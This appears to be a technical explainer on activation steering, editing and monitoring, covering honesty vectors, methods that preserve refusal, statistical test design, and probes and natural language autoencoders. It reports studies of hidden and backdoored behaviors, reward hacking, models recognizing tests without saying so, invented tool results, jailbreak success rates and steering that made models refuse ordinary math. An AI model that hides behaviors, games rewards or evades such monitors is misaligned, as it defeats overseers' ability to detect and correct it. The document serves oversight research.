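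The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief under neutral conditions and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. They also compared the general quality of steered and unsteered answers, with a score of 50% meaning that the two were equally good.

| Measure | No steering | Same vector everywhere | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
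| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Share of comparisons won against the unsteered model | – | about 9% | about 9% | about 42% |

In the game Among Us, impostors have to lie to the other players to win. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The mirror method's result is better evidence of honesty, because the target method made the model worse at ordinary tasks, so its impostors may have lost partly because they played worse.

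Steering with an honesty vector can make a model less honest. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) computed honesty vectors for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Steering at one layer lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 27.0 to 24.4, while spreading the steering over many layers, with the most in the middle, raised it to 33.9. Spreading the same total strength evenly or at random helped less, so a team has to test the whole procedure and can't rely on the vector's label.

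### Is a steered confession evidence?

The best evidence that steering can get a model to reveal the truth comes from AuditBench, a set of models that researchers trained to have a hidden behavior and not to admit it. An investigating agent found the behavior in 42–44% of cases without steering and in 83–91% with the new honesty vector. With the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, it found the behavior in 35–39% of cases, no better than without steering. The new vector was computed on the original Llama, before anyone trained in the hidden behaviors, so it couldn't have contained the secrets. The details must have come from the altered models or from the investigator's guesses.

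These figures don't measure how often steering makes a model confess to something it doesn't do. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a hidden behavior and steering makes 9 of them confess. If it also makes 20% of the other 90 confess, there are 18 false confessions, and only a third of the confessions are true. If it instead makes 2% of the other 90 confess, more than four-fifths are true. Auditors therefore need to steer models that have nothing to hide, ask them the same leading questions and count the confessions.

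A model can be honest on MASK and still be wrong, because MASK checks whether its statements agree with its beliefs, and it may hold false beliefs about itself. Honesty on MASK also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. The researchers also steered a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Its honesty rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers to other questions were still misaligned, down from 40.7%.

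When a model confesses to something while being steered, auditors do best to treat the confession as a lead. If it includes a trigger phrase, they can try that phrase on the unsteered model. If the model reports deleting a file, they can check the logs. A confession with no details to check, such as "I have been hiding my goals", is much weaker evidence, because steering could have made those words more likely even if the model has no hidden goals.

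### Recording which answers came from an altered model

The text of an answer usually doesn't reveal whether someone was steering the model, and models are unreliable at reporting it themselves. The software that applies the steering should therefore label each output and store the following with it:

- the exact version of the model;
- the vector, the data used to compute it, and the formula, strength, layers and token positions;
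- when the steering started and stopped;
- answers to the same prompt with no steering and with a control vector;
- any outputs the team excluded, and why.

The model version matters because an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to suppression than the final one did. Anthropic reasonably left garbled transcripts out of its analysis, but readers need to know how many there were to judge how badly the steering disturbed the model.

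The label should also cover everything that follows in the same conversation. Stored activations can carry a vector's effect into later turns even after the team removes the vector, as in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Clearing those activations isn't enough if a steered answer remains in the conversation, since the model will read it. To get an unaffected answer, the team has to go back to the last turn before the steering began. It should also keep unlabeled steered transcripts out of training data, or a later model could learn from a confession or a blackmail attempt that only steering produced.

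Developers also need to date their policy changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 records that an earlier version of the card described the original, hidden safeguards on frontier model development. This helps readers work out which policy applied on a given day, but only a label on an answer could establish whether steering had affected it.

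## Can an intervention be built to leave refusal and reporting alone?

Researchers have built several kinds of intervention that change one behavior and are meant to leave others alone. Most add refusal and are designed to protect ordinary usefulness. A team that wants shorter answers or an updated fact instead needs a change that leaves refusal and reporting as they were, but much of the mathematics is the same.

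### Removing a protected direction

If r is a direction of length 1 that a team wants to protect, the simplest design removes the part of the steering vector v that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v·r)r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r = (0, 0.6, 0.8) carries refusal and adding v = (2, −3, 1) makes answers shorter. The dot product v·r is −1.8 + 0.8 = −1, so adding v also reduces the refusal component. Removing v's component along r gives v′ = (2, −2.4, 1.8), whose dot product with r is zero. The team removes r only from the vector, not from the residual stream, so the model can still produce its own refusal signal.

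But suppose refusal also depends on a second direction, s = (0, 0.8, −0.6). The original vector pushes against s three times as hard as against r, since v·s = −3. The projection doesn't change this, since v′·s is also −3. It protects only the direction the team names, and later layers can still turn v′ into a push against r. This fits the small benefit Li and colleagues found from removing the refusal direction from steering vectors.

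*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) compared this projection with the optimization method described earlier, which learns what direction to remove. On harmful prompts, the optimization is meant to keep words such as "cannot" at least as probable in the first four tokens as they were without steering.

They steered three models toward three traits and tested them on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers.

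| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

In the two Qwen models, the corrected vectors made harmful answers rarer than they were without steering, so the method strengthened refusal.

These averages hide some remaining damage. One of the vectors was meant to increase corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. At strength 1.5, with a jailbreak prompt that dictates how the answer begins, the original corrigibility vector raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by 47.2 points, and the corrected version still raised it by 12.5.

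The correction had few other side effects. The intended effect kept 88% of its size in Qwen2.5-14B and grew slightly in the other two models. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most 4.2 points compared with the original vector, and scores on four general benchmarks mostly rose or fell by a few points. But the search needed its limits on lost steering effect and extra false refusals. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in one test, false refusals rose by 50 points.

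A team has to repeat the search for every vector, and the search took about 90 minutes on one GPU for the smaller models. The directions learned for different traits overlapped but were not the same. When Li and Kasneci averaged three of them and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, the rise in harmful answers shrank from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for that vector eliminated the rise.

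### Changes that have no effect on chosen inputs

A null-space constraint protects a set of inputs, so the team doesn't have to know which directions matter. The team runs the model on those inputs, records the activations that enter a layer, and makes them the columns of a matrix K. If it then adds Δ to the layer's weights, the outputs for these inputs change by ΔK. To protect them, it needs

ΔK = 0.

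The team can guarantee this by finding the eigenvectors of KKᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero. If KKᵀx = 0, then xᵀKKᵀx = ‖Kᵀx‖² = 0, so x is at right angles to every recorded activation. Let these eigenvectors, each of length 1, be the columns of U₀, and let P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Then PK = 0, so the change Δ = MP leaves the protected outputs unchanged for any matrix M.

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, applies this idea to factual edits. For a single fact, the smallest edit that satisfies the constraint has the same form as ROME's, with P in place of C⁻¹:

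Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(Pk\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀPk\*).

ROME's C⁻¹ makes large changes to common inputs less likely, whereas P rules out any change to the protected ones.

For example, suppose the protected keys are (4, 0, −3) and (4, 5, −3). Only one direction is at right angles to both, n = (0.6, 0, 0.8), so P = nnᵀ. Let the key for the invented company Norvane be k\* = (1, 2, 3), and suppose the new headquarters requires the output to change by (0, 6). Since n·k\* = 3, the edit adds

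(0, 2) × (n·k)

to the output for any key k. For the two protected keys this is zero, and for Norvane it is (0, 6). But a new key (5, 1, 0) that has nothing to do with Norvane also has n·k = 3, so its output changes by the full (0, 6). The constraint gives no protection to inputs that use directions missing from the sample.

### Adding refusal only where it is needed

The same constraint can also control steering. AlphaSteer uses it to avoid the side effects of making a model refuse more on every input. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured these side effects in Phi-3 Mini by clamping refusal features (holding their coefficients at chosen values). Higher values made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also refuse more safe ones and score lower on benchmarks. One feature did less damage than another for the same gain in refusal. According to the paper's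 abstract, performance fell even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal, which suggests that these features also contribute to general capabilities.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the constant steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

h becomes h + λΔh, with Δ = MP.

Here λ is the strength. The team builds P from about 14,000 harmless prompts, so Δh should be close to zero for harmless inputs. It then fits M by regularized least squares so that Δh is close to the refusal direction for 2,000 malicious prompts. In the three-dimensional example, if (1, 2, 3) came from a malicious prompt and r were the refusal direction, Δ = rnᵀ/3 would add r to that activation and nothing to the two protected ones.

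The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the refusal direction to every input. The first number in each cell is the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused, averaged over seven attacks. The second is the model's average score on four tests of usefulness.

| Steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 67.1 | 20.6% / 77.6 | 24.7% / 63.8 |
| Refusal direction on every input | 100% / 29.1 | 100% / 19.7 | 99.4% / 2.4 |
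| AlphaSteer | 91.9% / 67.3 | 97.3% / 75.9 | 98.2% / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' usefulness, at least at this size, but the result depends on the steering strength. On two versions of an attack that flips the characters of a request, the steered model refused 2% and 0% of attempts at strength 0.4, and 99% and 84% at the default strength of 0.5.

The protection is also approximate. The 14,000 varied prompts will normally use all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B at least slightly, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% as zero. To check whether the sample represents new inputs, they measure the share of a new activation b that lies in the protected directions:

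coverage = ‖P_k b‖² / ‖b‖².

Here P_k projects onto the k directions that harmless training activations use most. The unprotected key (5, 1, 0) has squared length 26, of which 9 lies along n, so its coverage is 17/26, or 0.65. In Llama, average coverage of harmless test prompts ranged from 0.959 to 0.993 across layers.

The coverage formula squares lengths, so even at a coverage of 0.96, the unprotected part is √0.04, or 20%, as long as the whole activation. The method still worked at lower coverage. When Sheng and colleagues left all mathematics out of the harmless sample, coverage of mathematics prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.92, but Llama's accuracy didn't fall. Qwen's fell from 95% to 91% on one of the two mathematics tests, which used 100 questions.

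Other methods protect the same things. *DNAlign* (2026) projects its steering signals into the null space of neutral prompts. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects weight updates during safety training into the null space of activations that represent general capability.

### Steering only when a signal crosses a threshold

Another option is conditional steering. CAST, by Lee and colleagues, compares an activation with a learned condition vector and adds a refusal vector only if their cosine similarity falls on a chosen side of a threshold. Other inputs get no steering at all, which is better protection than a null space offers, but any input that meets the condition is steered at full strength.

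When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, all three models scored 0% on both mathematics tests because they refused to solve the problems. The signals had fallen in the range that triggers steering. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in Llama-3.1-8B, with a threshold that CAST's own search procedure had chosen. Both groups were promoting a rival method, but their agreement makes it less likely that careless testing explains the result.

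AdaSteer makes the switch gradual. According to Kwon and colleagues, it adjusts the steering strength using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal.

Kwon and colleagues' own method, ALTSTEER, averages the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction over all layers and steers if the average is positive. Once steering starts, the refusal vector weakens, while a second vector, for explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative, strengthens. At a quarter of the maximum answer length, the refusal vector is at half its initial strength and the second vector is at one and a half times its initial strength. Before using the second vector, Kwon and colleagues remove its component along the refusal direction with the projection formula above. They report that the method preserved usefulness on harmless requests.

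ALTSTEER's signal measures how strongly the model already tends to refuse, which is a weakness for a team that is changing something else in the model. If an earlier edit had reduced that tendency, the signal might stay below zero on a harmful request, and the extra refusal would not switch on.

A gate can also choose the direction of steering. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao wanted to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room. They append a positive reply such as "Sure" to the request, measure how the activation changes, and compare that change with the average for harmful requests. If the similarity is below a threshold, they steer the model away from refusal. Otherwise, they steer it toward refusal.

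This is closer to what a team needs when making an unrelated change, because it aims to improve usefulness while preserving refusal. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals of safe prompts on one benchmark fell from 58% to 9.2%, while refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 100% to 93.5%. In the other three models, refusals of unsafe prompts fell by between 1 and 4.5 points. General capability changed little, with summary quality within about 1% of its earlier level. These results are for direct requests, and Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal does much more damage when a jailbreak prompt accompanies the request.

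### Limiting how far an activation can move

*Activation capping* lets an activation vary freely within a normal range and intervenes only when it leaves that range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to a model's persona. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the axis is the average activation during ordinary assistant answers minus the average while the model plays other roles. Let a be this direction, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest value allowed. If h·a is below τ,

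h becomes h + (τ − h·a)a.

With τ = 2, an activation at 0.5 along the axis moves up to 2, and one at 3 stays where it is.

In one test conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant persona while talking with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers replayed this and other conversations with capping at every token, and the harmful behavior decreased. The replays kept the original user messages, although a real user might have answered the capped model differently. Because these were individual cases, they don't establish how often capping helps or how much it worsens performance on ordinary tasks.

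A similar floor under the refusal direction, used while steering for something else, would need a gate that restricts it to harmful requests. Unlike the persona value, the refusal value is normally low for harmless requests, so an ungated floor high enough to preserve refusal of harmful requests would make the model refuse harmless ones too.

### Protecting refusal while something else changes

Null-space constraints can protect refusal too. The team has to fill the matrix K with activations from harmful requests instead of harmless ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, tested this during fine-tuning, with a method called GuardSpace:

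1. Run harmful prompts through the model and record the inputs X to each weight matrix W.
2. Split W into parts that matter more and less for those inputs. Freeze the important parts and use the least important ones as the starting point for a small trainable addition, BA.
3. Build P from X and train BAP instead of BA, so that the addition always has zero effect on X.

If the first layer gives the same outputs for the sampled prompts, the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on up the network. The last position of each prompt determines the first token of the answer, so an exact constraint would keep that token unchanged. The constraint would not directly protect the rest of the answer or prompts outside the sample.

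Training only on harmless mathematics problems is the fairest test of a change unrelated to refusal. Before training, 2.4% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA raised this to 8.8%, compared with 2.8% for GuardSpace and 2.4% for AsFT, a competing method. Mathematics accuracy was 24.6% with LoRA, 26.0% with GuardSpace and 23.2% with AsFT. GuardSpace therefore prevented most of the increase in harmful answers without lowering accuracy, but AsFT protected refusal about as well.

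GuardSpace's advantage appeared when 10% of the training examples were unsafe. The rate of harmful answers was 56.0% with LoRA, 14.4% with AsFT and 3.6% with GuardSpace. Removing the projector P from GuardSpace raised the rate to 52.0%, so most of the reduction came from the null-space constraint. GuardSpace also needed a large enough sample of harmful prompts, since the rate was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

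*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar projection on every weight update and adds a separate constraint on activations. Freezing the neurons that seem responsible for safety is a weaker alternative. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes an analysis in which freezing them did not generally prevent fine-tuning attacks. Changes elsewhere in the model can still alter the inputs to the frozen neurons.

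For steering, the reverse of AlphaSteer would build P from harmful requests and fit M to produce the desired trait on other inputs. A constant steering vector can't leave harmful requests unchanged because it adds the same amount to every input. Experiments by Li and Kasneci and by Zhang and colleagues show that a team can protect refusal during some unrelated changes, but they don't test this reversed version of AlphaSteer.

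### Could the same constraint protect reporting?

The experiments above all measured refusal, harmful answers or usefulness, but not whether a model can still report on itself. Other researchers may have tested this. Mathematically, an intervention could be built to leave self-reporting alone, since K can hold activations from any input, including questions about the model's own state.

Reporting is harder to protect than refusal, however, because the right answer can change. A model should refuse a request for malware both before and after an edit that shortens its answers. But if someone asks whether it tends to give long answers, the edit changes the accurate reply, and a constraint that kept the old one would make the report false. A gate that switches steering off whenever someone asks about the model's state has a related problem, because the answer will describe the unsteered model.

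Concept injection avoids part of this difficulty because the correct answer depends on which concept the researchers inject, and an edit for brevity should not change that answer. A team could record activations from sham runs and from trials with many concepts, and add them to K. This would preserve the model's responses to different internal states instead of a single fixed answer.

Each key added to K leaves less room for the intended change. In the three-dimensional example, also protecting the key (5, 1, 0) would leave no direction at right angles to all three keys, making the edit for Norvane impossible. A real model has far more dimensions, but the team would need to protect keys from ordinary text, harmful requests and reports together.

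Methods that add refusal may even make reporting worse, since Macar and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction made Gemma3-27B report injected concepts much more often. AlphaSteer's harmless sample came from ordinary instructions and mathematics problems. An injected concept could move an activation outside the directions this sample protects, and AlphaSteer might then push the model toward refusing a question about its own state.

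A direct experiment could start from GuardSpace. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model with only harmful prompts in K, a second with concept-injection trials added to K, and a third with no constraint. They would then test all three copies and the original model on concept injection, using concepts not in K.

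## How can damage be caught while an intervention is running?

Constraints protect only the directions and inputs that a team thought to include. To catch other damage, the team has to test the model while the change is in place and still easy to remove. The procedure below combines steps that experiments have used separately. It is not an established standard, and those experiments don't show how much damage the whole sequence would catch.

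### A test procedure

1. Record a baseline. Run the unaltered model on a fixed set of prompts that includes plain harmful requests, the same requests with jailbreak prompts, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and concept-injection trials. Save the answers, and the activations at several layers.
2. Apply the change in a temporary form. Steering and ablation can run as removable hooks, and a LoRA edit can stay in a separate file, called an adapter, until the tests are over.
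3. Raise the dose in steps, for example 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned strength. For an adapter, the dose is a multiplier on the matrix it adds.
4. At each step, include sham runs, with the dose set to zero, and runs with a random vector that shifts the model's predictions about as much as the real change does.
5. At each step, test refusal and reporting on the baseline prompts, and have people read a sample of the written answers.
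6. Read the activations separately, with a tool that doesn't rely on what the model says about itself.
7. Stop if any measure crosses a threshold fixed before the first step, and go back to the last dose that passed.

Step 3 requires a full test at every dose because, as Hewitt demonstrated, one vector can do different things at different strengths.

Some evidence suggests that the temporary form in step 2 is a good preview of the permanent one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well probes still worked on fine-tuned models, with the adapter either separate or merged into the weights. In 720 tests of each form, the two forms gave different results only three times on whether a probe had lost a lot of accuracy. The comparison didn't cover refusal, so a team should still repeat the refusal tests after merging.

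The controls in step 4 help identify the cause of any damage. If sham runs differ from the baseline, the software has a fault or the answers vary by chance. If the random vector does as much damage as the real one, the cause is probably the size of the disturbance, and a lower dose may help. If the real vector does more damage, its direction matters, and the team can try removing the harmful part of the vector.

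Comparison with random vectors also shows whether an effect depends on the chosen direction or would occur with any steering. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger activates, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for detecting such models. This worked no better than steering along random directions, which suggests that a direction that reveals a behavior doesn't necessarily control it.

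The threshold in step 7 works like the surgeon's alarm for a shrinking muscle response. Duan similarly defined limits before the main experiment, counting a fall of 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and any probe below 0.70 as unusable. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the intervention passes.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose a steered model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If it actually complies with a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures is

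(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a model fails on a proportion p of requests, the chance that it passes all 300 independent test prompts is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is about 0.0099, so a team that sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other test sizes with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and only if the prompts are reasonably independent. Thirty requests, each worded ten ways, provide less information than 300 different requests.

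Small tests miss a lot. Suppose a vector breaks refusal on 5 prompts out of a set of 100, and the team tries a random 20 of them. The chance of missing all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32.

The team would have to try 45 of the 100 to bring this chance below 5%.

Many models fail on some prompts even before the intervention, so the team has to compare two refusal rates, p₁ before and p₂ after. A standard approximation for the number of prompts in each condition is

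n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per condition.

That figure assumes different prompts in the two conditions. One set may then happen to be harder than the other, and the calculation has to allow for this. If the team uses the same prompts both times, each prompt serves as its own control, and only those whose result changes matter. Let x be the share that the model refused before but not after, and y the share that changed the other way. Then

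n = 7.85 × [x + y − (x − y)²] / (x − y)².

If steering breaks refusal on 6% of prompts and repairs it on 1%, the refusal rate again falls by five points, but the team needs only about 210 prompts. The table assumes throughout that steering repairs refusal on 1% of prompts.

| Refusal rate before and after | Different prompts, per condition | Same prompts both times |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 90 |
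| 95% and 90% | 430 | 210 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,200 | 780 |
| 95% and 94% | 8,200 | 2,300 |

Pairing helps because when the model firmly refuses a prompt in one condition, it usually refuses it in the other too. Pairing would not help if the results in the two conditions were unrelated.

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 prompts before steering and 89 of 100 after. If the two conditions used different prompts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If they used the same prompts, and steering broke six refusals and repaired none, the chance is 3%. When the model samples its answers at random, some results will change even in sham runs, so the team should count those changes too.

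A small test can miss real damage, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the intervention is safe. A better rule is to continue only if the upper end of the plausible loss is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 3 percentage points, and two tests each find a loss that isn't statistically significant. In the first, the model loses 9 refusals and gains 2 across 430 prompts. The estimated loss is 1.6 points, with an upper limit of about 2.9 at 95% confidence, so the intervention passes. In the second, the model loses 2 refusals and gains none across 100 prompts. The upper limit is about 4.3 points, so the team needs to test more prompts.

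Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Four doses and three measures make 12 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. A team can deal with this by repeating any failed test on fresh prompts. Loosening the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would let more real damage through.

### Scores that miss the damage

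Even a large test can miss damage if it measures the wrong thing. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. This is likely because a multiple-choice answer usually depends on one token, the letter, whereas a written answer can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens. If steering gave each token an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, the model would still choose its letter normally 99.5% of the time, but only 22% of its 300-token answers would be unaffected.

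A model reports and refuses in writing, so oversight depends on its ability to write coherently. A model that scores as well as before on general knowledge may no longer be able to give a coherent account of what it did. Some automatic judges count nonsense as safe, so the team should record incoherent answers to harmful requests separately from refusals and treat a rise in them as damage.

Averages can also hide the fact that an intervention mostly affects something other than its target. A 2025 study of social bias, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate bias scores hid this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering makes stereotyped sentences 10% less likely and unrelated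 sentences 50% less likely. A score based only on the stereotyped sentences would improve slightly, and the team might conclude that the method had worked.

The researchers hypothesize that fine-tuning crowds activations into fewer directions, so that a vector for one behavior also affects others. If so, a vector that a team tested only on a base model could behave quite differently in the chat model that people use.

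### Reading activations with probes

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it can work whether or not the model is willing or able to describe them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then looked for ordinary internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described a system that hid information in an image so that it could cheat later. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than suspicious code.

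According to Goodfire, the probes caught cheating that a second language model missed when it read the first model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They also worked well on examples other than those used to build them. A team could run such a probe at every dose of an intervention to check whether it has made cheating more common.

Accuracy would be a poor way to judge these probes. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Where 96% of runs involve reward hacking, a probe that flags every run is right 96% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common reward hacking is.

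Probes can also learn to recognize words instead of what they are supposed to detect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests for this by training probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On these prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text.

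On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos had not used for training, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They partly detect the appearance of harm, so a team learns more from changes in a probe's scores during an intervention than from any single score.

Such a probe can help explain a fall in refusals. If a steered model complies with more harmful requests but the probe still separates them from harmless ones, the model probably still represents the harm and has lost only its tendency to refuse. If the probe no longer separates them, the model may have lost the ability to tell them apart, or the probe may no longer work on the altered model.

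Probes can't replace testing whether the model can report an alteration, because a probe may find information that the model can't use in its answers. In the masked introspection study, probes identified most of the alterations that the models failed to report.

The choice of which layers to monitor also matters. *Stories in Space* (2026) used probes to follow the effect of steering through a model. Steering a single layer had an effect there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's behavior did not change. A team that read only the steered layer would therefore overestimate the intervention's effect. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output.

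Probing the steered layer can also be circular. If a team adds an honesty vector and probes the same direction, the score will rise even if the model is no more honest, because the probe is measuring the added vector. Probes at later layers, for properties other than the target, are more informative.

### Translating activations into text

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces a free description of an activation and could reveal damage that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short text z. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads z and tries to recover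 the activation. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns to predict h from the text, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement to write texts from which the reconstructor can succeed.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from their style. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

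Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. The scoring was similar to that for the activation oracle. It used 50 sampled tokens per answer, and one mention of a test was enough to flag the transcript. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test aloud.

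The NLA's readings also changed with the direction and strength of the steering. When the researchers steered Opus 4.6 toward recognizing tests, the NLA flagged more transcripts on all six evaluations, and when they steered it the other way, the NLA flagged fewer. In older transcripts from three further evaluations, where steering against recognition had increased in steps, the share of flagged transcripts fell at each step. A team needs this kind of evidence before it relies on a reader during an intervention.

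The method can still miss what is plain in the text. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that only read the answers, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the model's mention of the test. Even tokens next to the mention often gave no sign of it.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model had been reading. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. A separate model that saw only the descriptions still correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about features of the text such as topic, sentiment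 and grammar.

The two results are compatible because the descriptions often get the subject right and the details wrong. In one example, the source text gave the real name of a man who used a stage name. The NLA correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three different made-up names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens.

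These checks cover claims about the text, which people can verify. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to test but matter more to overseers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't support claims of this second kind, because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They accept that some state in Opus 4.6 differs between tests and real use. But that state could represent an artificial style or the format of a benchmark, and steering would then have changed the readings in the same way.

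The objection is strongest against reading an NLA description as a report of the model's beliefs. It matters less here, because a team that compares descriptions before and during an intervention mainly wants to know whether something has changed, and can investigate the change by other means. If the descriptions begin to mention deception only when the vector is on, that is worth investigating even if "deception" is the wrong word.

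Stronger evidence comes from tasks where researchers know what the model did. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which the model invented the missing information without admitting it. Some natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the invented passages mentioned "mock license records" or fake results. In transcripts without an invention, about 1% of descriptions raised a false alarm. The results varied too much between training runs for the paper to use this test to compare versions of the method.

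Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims in the NLA's descriptions by rewarding accurate statements during a short final phase of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The short final phase made the NLA less sensitive to injected steering vectors, so a version that describes ordinary text more accurately may be worse at detecting an intervention.

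NLAs also appear to be poor at explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could tell if a misleading hint had caused Qwen's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They found that changes that improved the NLA on most other tests did not help with this one, and suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. A team can find that out more directly by removing the hint, or the steering vector, and running the model again.

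The method is also limited by the compute it needs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes need so little compute that they can run on every answer, so it is sensible to use an NLA only where a probe flags a possible problem and at a random sample of other places.

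### Does the reader still work after the change?

Teams usually fit a probe to the unaltered model. An intervention changes the activations the probe reads, so a normal score could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the probe has stopped working.

Steering shifts a probe's score at the steered layer by the same amount for every input, just as it shifts a refusal score. Suppose a probe flags requests that score above zero. If harmful requests normally score about 2 and harmless ones about −2, a shift of −3 moves them to −1 and −5. The probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones (an AUROC of 1), but it no longer flags anything. The team can correct this by running known harmful and harmless requests with the steering vector on and choosing a new cutoff. At later layers the shift will differ between prompts, and a new cutoff may not be enough.

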